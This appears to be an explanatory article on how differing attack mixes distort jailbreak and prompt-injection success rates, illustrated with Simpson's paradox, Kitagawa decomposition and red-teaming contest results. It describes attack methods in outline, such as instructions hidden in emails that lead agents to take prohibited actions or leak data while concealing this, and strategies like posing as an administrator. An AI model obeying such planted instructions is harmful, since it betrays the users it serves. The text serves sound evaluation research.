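# Standardizing Jailbreak Success Rates When Models Face Different Attack Mixes

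## What a jailbreak success rate measures and why attack mixes differ

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, to refuse certain requests, such as a request for help with building a weapon. A jailbreak is a prompt crafted to draw out what the model would normally refuse. Red teaming is the wider activity of attacking a model to find out how it misbehaves. The attackers may be hired experts, volunteers in a public contest or other AI models. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 on automated attackers. Red teams used to report mainly examples of what had gone wrong, but increasingly they also report an attack success rate, which readers use to rank models by safety.

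Such a ranking can be wrong because a model's jailbreak success rate depends both on how easily the model breaks and on which attacks it received, and two models often receive different attacks. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they compare death rates between a country with many old people and a country with few. They correct for it with a method called standardization, which applies fairly directly to jailbreaks.

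### Attempts, goals and judges

An attack goal is what the attacker wants from the model, such as instructions for making a phishing site. An attack attempt is one try at getting it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls the goal a "base harmful prompt", meaning the request in its plain form, and treats the attack as a transformation of that request, such as an added suffix or a change of encoding. An attacker can therefore try many attacks for one goal and reuse one technique across many goals. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, with hazard categories that describe the harmful outcome and attack categories that describe the mechanism used to produce it.

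A judge then decides whether the attempt worked. The judge can be a person, a program that searches the response for certain words, or another language model. Formally it is a function that takes the response and the original request and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. (Judges make mistakes, and may make more of them on some models than on others, which is a separate problem from the one here.)

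The attack success rate is the share of successes, and it can correctly be calculated over attempts or over target behaviours, with very different results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 participants attacked 13 models by hiding instructions in emails, web pages and files that an AI agent reads. These attacks are closely related to jailbreaks. They succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but participants broke it at least once on 13 of the 37 target behaviours, or 35%.

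The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. In that contest, participants could try an attack and see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. After removing duplicates, the organisers had 271,588 tries, 67,634 submissions and 8,648 successes. They divided successes by tries, which gives an overall rate of about 3.2%. Dividing by submissions would have given about 12.8%.

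Counting goals also has a drawback, because determined attackers eventually reach nearly all of them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest, with about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, in which every model failed at least once on every target behaviour. The goal-level rate was therefore 100% for every model and could not rank them, so the organisers compared them by attempt-level rate instead. The crude rate is all successes divided by all attempts, with no adjustment for the kind of attack.

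### The crude rate as a weighted average

Suppose an evaluator sorts a model's attempts into attack types, so that each attempt falls into exactly one. The types might be role-play, where the attacker asks the model to act a part, and multi-turn attacks, where the attacker works towards the goal over several messages. Write $n_k$ for the number of attempts of type $k$, $s_k$ for the number of those that succeeded, and $N$ for all attempts together. Then

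$$\text{crude rate} = \frac{\sum_k s_k}{N} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N} \times \frac{s_k}{n_k}$$

The first fraction in each product is the share of the model's attempts that fell into type $k$, and these shares together are the model's attack mix. The second fraction is the type-specific rate, the model's success rate within that type. The crude rate equals each type's share of attempts times its type-specific rate, summed over all attack types. This holds without any assumption about models or attackers. A type that nobody tried has a share of zero and drops out of the sum, and the exercise gives no information about how the model would have performed against it.

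Model A, an invented example, fails on 10% of role-play attempts and 40% of multi-turn attempts. Two teams each make 1,000 attempts against it.

| | Role-play | Multi-turn | Crude rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 80 of 800 | 80 of 200 | 160 of 1,000 = 16% |
| Team 2 | 20 of 200 | 320 of 800 | 340 of 1,000 = 34% |

Model A is the same model in both rows. With two attack types, the gap between the crude rates equals the shift in share times the difference between the type-specific rates, here 0.6 × 30 points = 18 points. The mix therefore has a large effect on the crude rate of a model that resists most attacks but has one bad weakness, and no effect if the model fails equally often under every type. When two models differ in both mix and type-specific rates, their crude ranking can be the reverse of their ranking within every attack type, which is called Simpson's paradox.

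Shifts of this size and larger occur in practice. The automated attack system in *RedTWIZ* (2025), entered in an Amazon contest on the safety of coding assistants, could divide 200 attempts among seven attack strategies in several ways. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, 29.0% of attempts succeeded when they were divided evenly, and 70.5% succeeded when a planner moved attempts towards the strategies that had been working. The system wrote new attacks in each run, so some of the rise may be due to luck or better-written attacks, but chance alone would very rarely produce a gap of 41.5 points with 200 attempts per run.

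Against LLaMA 3.1 8B Instruct, the same change of planner raised the rate only from 78% to 84%. The published counts for the even division add up to 82%, which would make the increase even smaller. A small increase is roughly what the identity predicts, because five of the seven strategies already succeeded against LLaMA more than 80% of the time under the even division, so reallocating attempts could add little.

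### How attack mixes come to differ

Attack mixes can differ even in a carefully run study, because attackers in an open contest choose their targets. Dziemian and colleagues let participants move freely among models and scenarios, and report that effort was uneven. Gemini 2.5 Pro received about 19,600 attempts, while Claude Opus 4.5 received about 12,000. They hid the models' names and made the default choice effectively random, which prevented participants from singling out a famous model, but participants could still stay with a scenario once their attacks started to succeed.

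The organisers attribute the differences in success rates to the models themselves, because most models faced a similar number of distinct attackers, between 130 and 160, and success rates showed no clear correlation with that number. This seems a fair answer to the worry that some models got more attention, but it does not rule out differences in attack mix. The same 150 people could have spent most of their attempts on tool-use scenarios against one model and on coding scenarios against another, and across the contest tool-use attacks succeeded 4.82% of the time and coding attacks 2.51%.

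Automated attackers produce unequal mixes because they shift effort to the attacks that work. In the Amazon tournament, the *RedTWIZ* planner used code translation in 69 of its 200 attempts against the first of five anonymous defending models, 127 against the third, and 45 against the fifth. The third model's crude rate was 47.5%, and code translation alone accounts for 40 of those points (a share of 63.5% times a type-specific rate of 63%). *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a similar tool, which tracks the success rate of each attack and uses it to select later ones. Such a tool gives every model a mix fitted to its weaknesses. This is sensible for an attacker with a limited budget, but it makes the crude rates very hard to compare because each model has faced a different test.

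Some models join a contest late. GPT-5.1, for example, entered the Gray Swan contest at the start of the second wave, so its jailbreak success rate covers only attacks made from then on.

Other models cannot take certain inputs. Three of the models tested, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and SecAlign 70B, could not process images, so they skipped the scenarios in which an agent operates a computer through screenshots. They were tested on 29 behaviours, while the others were tested on 37. Gemini 2.5 Pro was most vulnerable in the skipped scenarios, where the attack success rate was 16.2%, compared with 8.9% for tool use. Its crude rate includes those scenarios, but the crude rates of the three text-only models do not.

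Test sets also change between model releases. Dziemian and colleagues plan to use new scenarios and the latest models in every round of their contest, because fixed sets of attacks become outdated. After the earlier, larger contest, its organisers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been included, on a curated subset of the attacks. A newer model's lower rate may therefore reflect better training or a different test, and the crude rates cannot separate the two.

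The instructions given to red teamers also influence the attack mix, though less visibly. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions vary along thirteen dimensions, including how narrowly they name the risk and whether they include examples. They then ran 22,500 attacks on five models, keeping the attacking model and its method fixed and varying only the instructions. Success rates were higher when the instructions included examples and lower when they included explicit definitions of harm. The experiment didn't measure the shares of different techniques, so part of the effect may come from better or worse attacks within a type. Still, an instruction that names one risk and omits another directs attempts toward the first.

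A fixed benchmark avoids most of this problem. Maple and colleagues gave eight models the same 264 requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards, first in plain form and then transformed by the same set of jailbreak techniques. Every model faces the same mix, so crude rates within that release can be compared directly. However, the benchmark covers only known, single-message attacks. The next version will include a wider set of attacks, so scores from different versions will again reflect different mixes.

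### Three uses of red teaming

How much the attack mix matters depends on what the red teaming is for. One purpose is to show that a flaw exists, which Chouldechova and colleagues call an "existence proof" and exempt from their criticism of success-rate comparisons. If a tester can repeatedly get a model to produce a dangerous output, the model can produce it, regardless of what other attacks the tester tried or how often. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how strong this evidence is. If the procedure has a probability ε of raising a false alarm, one reproduced failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable of the behaviour by 1/ε. With a false-alarm probability of 5%, that is a factor of 20. The calculation doesn't depend on the attack mix, and a team looking for flaws is right to concentrate its attempts wherever the model seems weak.

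Estimating one model's rate is different, because any rate depends on the test conditions. Kaur lists these as the way of eliciting the behaviour, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling of attempts. Changing any of them can change the rate even if the model stays the same. For example, zero failures in 520 independent prompts puts a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on the failure rate, but that bound applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the test prompts. A model could pass such a test and still fail constantly in use if it were weak against a type of attack that was rare in the test but common among real attackers. An evaluator who reports a single rate has therefore chosen a mix of attacks, knowingly or not, and readers can learn little from the rate without knowing that mix.

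Ranking models is harder still, partly because it takes larger samples. Kaur calculates that a model with a true failure rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a failure. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model. More attempts solve the sample size problem but don't correct for unequal attack mixes. If the two teams in the table had made a million attempts each, Model A would still have scored 16% with one and 34% with the other, only with smaller margins of error.

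Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish between describing what happened in a test and inferring something beyond it. Reporting that one model's crude rate was 16% and another's was 34% only describes the results. Concluding that the first model is safer is an inference, and it requires both figures to be estimates of comparable quantities. Finding a flaw doesn't require such an inference, so a correction for the attack mix is needed only when estimating a rate or ranking models. For a ranking, the correction has to estimate how the models would have ranked if all had faced the same attacks.

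## How the safer model can end up with the higher overall rate

An invented data set shows how the reversal happens. It compares Model A from the earlier example with a second model, B. It also adds a third attack type, the plain request, where the attacker asks for the harmful content outright. Each model receives 1,000 attempts.

| | Plain requests | Role-play | Multi-turn | Crude rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
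| Model A | 2 of 200 = 1% | 30 of 300 = 10% | 200 of 500 = 40% | 232 of 1,000 = 23.2% |
| Model B | 12 of 600 = 2% | 45 of 300 = 15% | 50 of 100 = 50% | 107 of 1,000 = 10.7% |

Model A is safer than model B under every attack type. B fails twice as often as A on plain requests, 50% more often on role-play, and 25% more often on multi-turn attacks. But A's crude rate is more than double B's, so a buyer who compared only the crude rates would pick B, the less safe model.

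Multi-turn attacks break both models far more often than the other types. They make up half of the attempts on A but only a tenth of those on B, and they account for 200 of A's 232 failures. Most of the attempts on B are plain requests, which hardly ever work on either model.

The British statistician Edward Simpson described the effect in 1951, although Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had reported something similar about fifty years earlier, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021). Simpson's own figures were milder than the ones above, because an advantage found in both subgroups disappeared in the total but did not reverse. Among his 52 patients, half of the treated group and half of the untreated group recovered, which makes the treatment look useless. Yet treated men recovered more often than untreated men (about 61% against 57%), and treated women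 more often than untreated women (44% against 40%).

Two Australian health surveys from 2004–05 give a real example of the order reversing. They measured how common long-term circulatory problems, such as heart disease, were among Indigenous Australians and in the whole population.

| Age | Indigenous Australians | All Australians |
|---|---|---|
| 25–34 | 5% | 2% |
| 35–44 | 12% | 4% |
| 45–54 | 22% | 14% |
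| 55 and over | 42% | 33% |
| Overall | 12% | 18% |

Indigenous Australians had more disease in each listed age group and less disease overall. They were a much younger population, and circulatory disease mostly comes late in life. Age does here what attack type does in the invented data. (The list starts at 25, so it leaves open whether the same order held among children and young adults.)

### Splitting the gap into a rate part and a mix part

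A's crude rate is 12.5 points above B's. In 1955, the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for working out how much of such a gap comes from the type-specific rates and how much from the mix. The method applies here because a jailbreak success rate is a sum of shares multiplied by rates. Kitagawa designed it for death rates, but *Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations* points out that it also works for probabilities, and generally for any overall figure of this form.

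Let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the shares of attempts on A and B that fell into type $k$, and let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the attack success rates on A and B within that type. Replacing B's within-type rates and attack mix with A's turns B's crude rate into A's, but how much each replacement changes the crude rate depends on which is made first.

Suppose the rates change first, while the mix is still B's. The crude rate falls by 3.1 points, because A is the safer model. Changing the mix then raises it by 15.6 points. If the mix changes first, while the rates are still B's, the crude rate rises by 19.2 points, and the change of rates then lowers it by 6.7. Both routes end at +12.5, and there is no good reason to prefer one of them. Kitagawa's formula takes the average of the two:

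$$\sum_k a_k p_k - \sum_k b_k q_k = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{a_k + b_k}{2}\,(p_k - q_k)}_{\text{rate part}} + \underbrace{\sum_k (a_k - b_k)\,\frac{p_k + q_k}{2}}_{\text{mix part}}$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side proves the identity. The cross terms $a_k q_k$ and $b_k p_k$ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel, leaving only the two crude rates. The rate part weights each difference in rates by the average of the two shares, and the mix part weights each difference in shares by the average of the two rates.

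| | Average share | Rate gap, A − B | Rate part | Share gap, A − B | Average rate | Mix part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 40% | −1 | −0.4 | −40 | 1.5% | −0.6 |
| Role-play | 30% | −5 | −1.5 | 0 | 12.5% | 0 |
| Multi-turn | 30% | −10 | −3.0 | +40 | 45% | +18.0 |
| Total | | | −4.9 | | | +17.4 |

The gap of +12.5 points is therefore the sum of −4.9 points from the rates and +17.4 points from the mix. The rate part equals the difference between the two models' standardized rates, 15.4% for A and 20.3% for B, when the standard is the average of their two attack mixes. *Same mortality change, different life expectancy change* (2026) notes the same result for death rates, with the average of the two populations as the standard.

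The mix part makes sense only as a total. Compared with B, A had 40% of its attempts moved from plain requests, which work 1.5% of the time on average, to multi-turn attacks, which work 45% of the time. That single shift produces the whole 17.4 points (0.4 × 43.5), so it would be odd to conclude from the table that plain requests lowered A's relative score by 0.6 points and multi-turn attacks raised it by 18.

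Kitagawa also offered a three-part version, which *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) describes alongside the one above. It starts from B and keeps the interaction, the effect of changing rates and mix together, as a separate term. For the invented data, the components are −3.1 for rates, +19.2 for mix and −3.6 for the interaction. The two-part formula splits the interaction equally between rates and mix. The two-part version is probably enough for an evaluator who wants to know whether the mix drove a ranking, but the three-part version shows how much the answer depends on the starting point.

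Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that the calculation needs only group shares and rates, not individual records, and that this helps when the underlying data are private. This also makes it suitable for red teaming, because a company can publish how many attempts and successes it recorded for each attack type without publishing any working attacks.

However, the split is only arithmetic and doesn't show what caused the difference. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease*, which uses it to compare deaths among women and men, warns that the method identifies no mechanism and cannot separate biology from differences in care or in how doctors fill in death certificates. Likewise, a rate part of −4.9 points would look the same whether A had better safety training or B had a more lenient judge.

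### When the ranking can reverse

A has the lower rate under every attack type, so the rate part is an average of negative numbers and is itself negative. The crude ranking can then reverse only if the mix part is positive and larger in size than the rate part, which means A, the safer model, must have received relatively more of the attacks that break models easily.

The safer model can't have the higher overall rate when both models face the same attack mix, because every share gap is then zero and so is the mix part. The number of attempts can still differ. A could receive 1,000 and B 5,000, as long as each attack type makes up the same fraction of both totals.

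A reversal is also impossible if one model's highest type-specific rate is below the other's lowest. A crude rate is a weighted average of the type-specific rates, so it always falls between the model's lowest and highest. A's crude rate must be between 1% and 40% for any attack mix. If B failed on at least 41% of attempts of every type, no choice of mixes could give A the higher crude rate. In the invented data, B's rates range from 2% to 50%, which overlaps almost completely with A's range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof by the statistician Yashaswini Mittal that whenever the ranges overlap, some group sizes produce a reversal. In the most extreme case here, A would face only multi-turn attacks and B only plain requests, giving crude rates of 40% for A and 2% for B.

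A much smaller imbalance can still give A the higher crude rate, even though A is safer against all three attack types. If B's mix stays the same, with 10% of attempts multi-turn, and role-play stays at 30% for both models, this happens once multi-turn attacks exceed about 18% of the attempts on A, about eight percentage points more than B's share.

It is hard to say how often this happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions simulations by Pavlides and Perlman (2009) that put the chance of a reversal at no more than 3%. But those simulations draw their tables at random, and the encyclopedia doubts that the figure carries over to real data, which researchers can group in many ways. Red-team data seem especially far from random. When attackers give up on what fails and switch to what works, a model that resists plain requests will tend to receive more of the stronger attacks,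 which is the pattern that produces reversals.

### Gaps that grow or shrink without reversing

An unequal mix can badly distort a comparison and still leave the ranking correct. In the example with role-play at 30%, suppose multi-turn attacks make up 15% of the attempts on A. A's crude rate is then about 9.6% against B's 10.7%, so A appears about one point safer, but with equal mixes the gap would be about three points. Tu, Gunnell and Gilthorpe (2008) treat all these cases together in *Simpson's Paradox, Lord's Paradox, and Suppression Effects are the same phenomenon*, because adjusting for a third variable can reverse, weaken or strengthen an association.

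Different attack mixes can also exaggerate the safer model's advantage, and this error can be as large as one that reverses the ranking. If A had received B's attack mix and B had received A's, the crude rates would have been 7.6% for A and 29.9% for B. These rates rank the models correctly, but the gap of 22.3 points is more than twice the largest gap within any attack type. It would seriously mislead someone deciding whether A's extra safety justified a higher price.

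Dengue, a viral infection that mosquitoes spread, is a real case of a gap that shrank. The crude rate in Thailand rose from about 96 cases per 100,000 person-years in 2005–2009 to about 120 in 2020–2024. *Epidemiological shift in age distribution of dengue in Thailand, 2005–2024* uses Kitagawa's method to split this rise into a rate part of +43.9 and a composition part of −19.3. Dengue became more common in every age group, but the population grew older, and older Thais catch it much less often than children do. The change in age mix therefore offset almost half of the increase that the higher rates would have caused.

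Often each model will be safer against some attack types and less safe against others, so there is no single ranking for the overall rate to reverse. This is also true of the best-known example of Simpson's paradox, the 1973 graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. *When Numbers Mislead Us* (Charpentier, 2025) reprints the figures for six departments, which admitted 44.5% of male applicants and 30.4% of female applicants. Women had the higher admission rate in four of the departments and the lower rate in the other two. Kitagawa's formula splits the gap of −14.2 points for women into +3.6 from the admission rates and −17.8 from the mix of departments, because women applied more often to departments that admitted few applicants of either sex. The +3.6 is an average of advantages in some departments and disadvantages in others, so different weights could change it considerably.

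A reversal may also come and go while an exercise is still running. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021) prove in *Simpson's Paradox* that this can happen endlessly as data accumulate. They mention early Covid-19 data, in which the share of known cases that ended in death was higher in Italy than in China overall but lower within every age group, and they note that the pattern might not have held in later data. In the invented data, another 500 multi-turn attempts on B at the same 50% success rate would raise its crude rate from 10.7% to 23.8%, just above A's 23.2%. The two models would then change places on a public leaderboard, although neither had changed.

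### Why arithmetic cannot choose the right figure

The overall rate is sometimes more trustworthy than the type-specific rates. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) retells an example from Simpson, who relabelled the counts from his medical example of 52 patients as a pack of playing cards. A baby has played with the pack and preferred the red cards and the court cards (kings, queens and jacks), which are now dirtier than the rest. Being red is associated with being a court card among the clean cards and among the dirty cards, but not in the whole pack, and the whole-pack answer is obviously the sensible one. In the medical example, which has the same numbers, the sensible answer came from looking at men and women separately.

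The difference lies in how the data came about. According to Pearl's *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2013), Hernán, Clayton and Keiding (2011) observed that sex is a common cause in the medical story because it influences both who gets the treatment and who recovers. Dirt is a common effect, since a card's colour and its rank both influence how dirty it gets. Splitting the data by a common cause removes a misleading association, while splitting by a common effect creates one. An analyst can't tell from the counts which of the two a variable is.

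Under Pearl's back-door criterion, an evaluator can compare models within attack types if two conditions hold. The choice of model must not affect the attack type, and controlling for attack type must remove every link between the model and the outcome that does not come from the model's own safety.

Suppose a company gives Model A to a team of experts in multi-turn attacks and Model B to contractors who mostly type plain requests. Each model's overall success rate then depends partly on which team tested it, because the team determines the mix of attack types. Comparing A and B within each attack type removes this effect, so the type-specific rates, unlike the crude rates, give the right ranking.

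The first condition fails when the cause affects the outcome partly through the third variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example from Germund Hesslow, in which birth control pills promote blood clots through a chemical in the blood but also prevent pregnancy, which causes clots. Separating pregnant women from the others would leave out part of the pill's total effect, because preventing pregnancy is one way the pill affects clotting. The same problem arises if the attack type depends on the model's behaviour, as when an attacker starts a multi-turn attack only because the model has refused a plain request.

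The right figure also depends on the question. A hospital planner who needs to know what share of each population has circulatory disease should use the Australian totals of 12% and 18%, while a doctor assessing a patient of 50 should use the figures for that age group. If someone has to review every harmful response from the two exercises, the crude figures of 232 and 107 give the correct workload, but they don't measure which model is harder to jailbreak.

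A company choosing between the models can apply what Pearl calls the "sure-thing" theorem. If an action raises the probability of an outcome in every subgroup, it also raises it in the whole population, provided that the action doesn't change the relative sizes of the subgroups. Replacing B with A lowers the success rate of every attack type, so it also lowers the overall rate for any mix of attacks, as long as the mix stays the same after the switch. But attackers may adapt to the new model. If they moved from B's mix to A's, the company's overall rate would rise from 10.7% to 23.2% after it switched to the safer model. The company would still be better off with A, because B's rate would have been 29.9% under the same attacks.

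Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay disagree with Pearl that the paradox is fundamentally causal. They derive several conditions for a reversal from probability alone, and they argue that pooled and separated data can both be meaningful in the same context, depending on what one wants to know. They seem right about the arithmetic, and the hospital planner's case supports their second point. But their argument doesn't help much when comparing models' safety, because the evaluator still has to know why the attack mixes differed.

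They also question Pearl's warning that sometimes neither set of figures is correct, because they found no published example of Simpson's paradox where both were wrong. Red teaming could easily provide one. If the experts who tested Model A also wrote better role-play attacks than the contractors who tested Model B, then even the role-play rates of 10% and 15% come from attacks of different quality, and A is safer than its crude rate or its type-specific rates suggest.

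## Red-team results in which the ranking depended on the attacks

To show that a real ranking has reversed as it does for models A and B, an evaluator needs each model's attempts and successes within each attack type. Public red-teaming contests come closest to supplying these counts, because many people attack many models at once and the organisers publish some of the breakdowns. In several contests the ranking changed when the attacks changed, but no organiser reports a full reversal between two models.

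### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

In March 2026, Dziemian and colleagues reported on Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a three-week contest in which 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. In each scenario, an agent was doing an ordinary job, such as checking an inbox for urgent messages, and the participant controlled one piece of what it read, such as a marketing email. The attack had to make the agent do something harmful, such as marking a contract deadline as read, and in nearly every scenario it also had to keep any sign of this out of the agent's reply to the user.

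The agent used tools such as email or shopping services in 18 of the 41 scenarios, wrote code in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots in 8. The organisers used four of the scenarios in a pilot and excluded those results, leaving 37 scenarios.

The published success rate counts every try, so a successful attack that the participant never submitted for judging counts as a failure. A model's rate therefore depends slightly on how readily its attackers submitted. This probably matters little, because participants submitted about a quarter of their tries and only 13% of those submissions passed, so they don't seem to have held back many likely successes.

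About 3.2% of all attempts succeeded. Rates by model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% for Kimi K2.

Kimi K2 was one of the three text-only models that skipped the eight computer-use scenarios, in which Gemini did worst. A fair comparison between the two models has to leave those scenarios out. The organisers state that Gemini would still be the most vulnerable model without them, but by a much smaller margin.

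The weighted-average formula gives a rough idea of how much smaller. If participants spread their attempts on Gemini evenly over the 37 scenarios, 21.6% of those attempts were computer-use attacks, which succeeded 16.2% of the time. Gemini's rate on the other 29 scenarios would then be

$$\frac{8.5 - 0.216 \times 16.2}{0.784} \approx 6.4\%$$

The gap between Gemini and Kimi K2 shrinks from 3.7 points to 1.6. If a third of the attempts on Gemini had been computer-use attacks, its rate on the shared scenarios would have been slightly below Kimi K2's, and the crude ranking of the two models would have been wrong. The organisers' statement rules out a share that high, but the margin is not large.

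Gemini and Claude Opus 4.5 both faced all 37 scenarios, and here the ranking is secure.

| | Tool use | Computer use | All scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.6% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.9% | 16.2% | 8.5% |

Gemini failed about fifteen times as often in each setting, and no plausible difference in attack mix could produce a gap that large. Each model's overall rate is below both of its listed rates, so both must have done better on coding. Both models were weaker on computer use than on tool use, although across all models computer-use attacks succeeded less often (3.13%) than tool-use attacks (4.82%). Moving attempts from tool use to computer use would therefore raise the crude rates of these two models and lower those of most others, so an evaluator can't assume that a change in the mix makes the test harder for every model.

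To compare the latecomer GPT-5.1 fairly with the other twelve models, an evaluator would have to count only their second-wave attempts.

### Gemini's place in the replay

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks, unchanged, against all 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model in the contest, failed on 45% of them, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B and 51% for Nova 1 Premier. With this many attacks, the sampling error on each rate is about one percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain why Gemini's rate was lower than the other two. Claude Opus 4.5 remained the least vulnerable model, at 2.5%.

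Someone choosing between Gemini and Qwen3 VL would therefore make a different choice depending on which test they used. The top three models in the replay can all process images and faced the same attacks, so different attack mixes can't explain their order.

The replay changed more than the attack mix, so this isn't a clean case of Simpson's paradox. In the contest, participants adapted their attacks to the model they faced, and about 97% of attempts failed. The replay used only attacks that had already worked on at least one model, most of them found on the more vulnerable models, and nobody adapted them to their new targets. Only 230 of the 2,679 were computer-use attacks, Gemini's weak point. The success rates within each attack type must have changed along with the shares. A Simpson reversal would require attacks of every type to have succeeded more often against Qwen3 VL than against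 Gemini in the contest, and the replay can't establish that.

The contest measured how often people broke a model's safeguards when they could choose and refine their attacks, while the replay measured resistance to a fixed set of known attacks. Attacks may have been easier to adapt to Gemini, in which case both rankings are right.

### Did uneven effort produce the ranking?

Dziemian and colleagues attribute the ranking to the models themselves, mainly because most models faced a similar number of attackers (130 to 160) and that number was not clearly linked to success rates. They add that successes against each model accumulated fairly steadily and that the models' order hardly changed during the contest.

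We can't tell much about attackers' skill or their mix of attacks from how many there were. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so two models could each have had 150 attackers and still have received very different amounts of attention from these participants.

A single participant could greatly affect a model's measured success rate. The organisers found 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all from one person, that presented the conversation as a simulation. They worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. If that person had spent more time on one model than on another, the first model's rate would have risen even though the model was no weaker. The organisers also link sudden rises in the number of successes against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 to the discovery of such templates, which suggests that the attack mix changed during the contest, at different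 times for different models.

Even so, differences in the attack mix could explain only a small part of the overall 17-to-1 gap between Gemini and Claude Opus 4.5. Across all models, tool-use attacks succeeded not quite twice as often as coding attacks, so switching from only coding attacks to only tool-use attacks would less than double the success rate of a model that followed this pattern. The technique seems to matter even less. The organisers labelled the attempts with 27 strategies, such as faking an error message or claiming to be an administrator, and 24 of them had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%.

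Differences in the attack mix matter more when models are close together, especially in comparisons of single scenarios. Participants failed to break Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios. If they spread their attempts evenly, its success rate in the other 13 was about 1.4%. Had they concentrated on those 13, its crude rate would have been above the 1.0% of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the 1.3% of Claude Haiku 4.5. Those two models also have scenarios in which they are weaker, so the ranking may still be right, but the number of attackers isn't enough to establish that.

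### The 2025 agent competition

The contest described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with almost 2,000 participants, 22 models and 44 scenarios. Participants could attack an agent directly, by chatting with it, or indirectly, by planting instructions in something it would read. The organisers published average success rates for both routes and for four kinds of violation.

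| What the agent did | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |
| Produced prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 8.9% |
| Adopted a conflicting objective | 7.0% | none reported | 7.0% |
| Leaked confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Any of these | 5.7% | 27.1% | 12.7% |

Indirect attacks succeeded almost five times as often as direct ones. This gap is much larger than the one between the Arena's settings, so differences in attack mix can distort rankings far more. Suppose two equally safe models both failed at the average rates of 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for indirect ones. If 20% of the attacks on one model and 50% of those on the other were indirect, their crude rates would be 10.0% and 16.4%.

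The table's ranking of violations, rather than models, depends on the attack mix. Direct attacks got agents to take a prohibited action less often (4.2%) than they got them to adopt a conflicting objective, such as putting profit above a legal price limit (7.0%). In the overall column the order reverses, with 15.9% for prohibited actions and 7.0% for conflicting objectives, because the figure for prohibited actions includes the much more successful indirect attacks, while the figure for conflicting objectives comes only from direct ones. The overall ranking is therefore wrong for the only type of attack the two categories share. This is not a full Simpson's paradox, because conflicting objectives have no indirect rate to compare.

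These rates also use a different denominator from the Arena's. The 2025 organisers divided successes by user sessions, which can contain many attempts, and got an average of 12.7%. Per attempt, the 2025 contest's rate was 3.4% (about 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts), almost the same as the Arena's 3.2%. Comparing 12.7% with 3.2% could therefore mislead a reader into thinking that agents had become four times safer within a year.

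OpenAI's o3 entered late, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it. By then, participants had had weeks to practise on the other models, and each week had brought new target behaviours. The model may have been safer than its crude rate suggests, because attacks that worked on it also tended to work on other models, a pattern the organisers found typical of attacks on the more robust models. This evidence is weak, since attacks written late in the contest may have transferred well simply because they were better.

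The organisers also replayed 4,700 attacks on 19 models. With one attack per target behaviour, the models failed on between 20% and 60% of behaviours. With ten attacks per behaviour, most models failed on nearly all of them. A test that allows ten attacks per behaviour is therefore barely able to distinguish models whose failure rates differ clearly after one.

### Public attack logs

Neither of these contests released its full records to the public. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) did, for a challenge in which 839 participants made 461,640 attempts to hijack a simulated email assistant. Each record gives the target model, the difficulty level and the defence. The organisers ranked the difficulty of these combinations by team success rate, which is the share of teams attempting a combination that eventually solved it. They rejected the raw success rate because it depends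 partly on where teams spent their effort. A team would often work on one combination for a long time and then reuse the winning attack on others, so the first looked hard and the rest looked easy.

GPT-4o-mini was harder to attack than Phi-3 by this measure. The team success rate still depends on which teams attempt which combinations, but the ranking of the defences stayed similar when the organisers counted only teams that had solved several combinations.

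The same project provides the clearest case of a ranking that depends on the attacks. In the second of the challenge's two phases, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Afterwards they ran their attack detectors on 25,323 attacks from the first phase and 3,688 from the second. One detector was a language model instructed to flag attacks. Others were versions of TaskTracker, which looks inside a model for signs that incoming text has changed the model's task.

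| Share of attacks detected | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 99.4% | 96.5% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3.5 | 94.9% | 99.1% |
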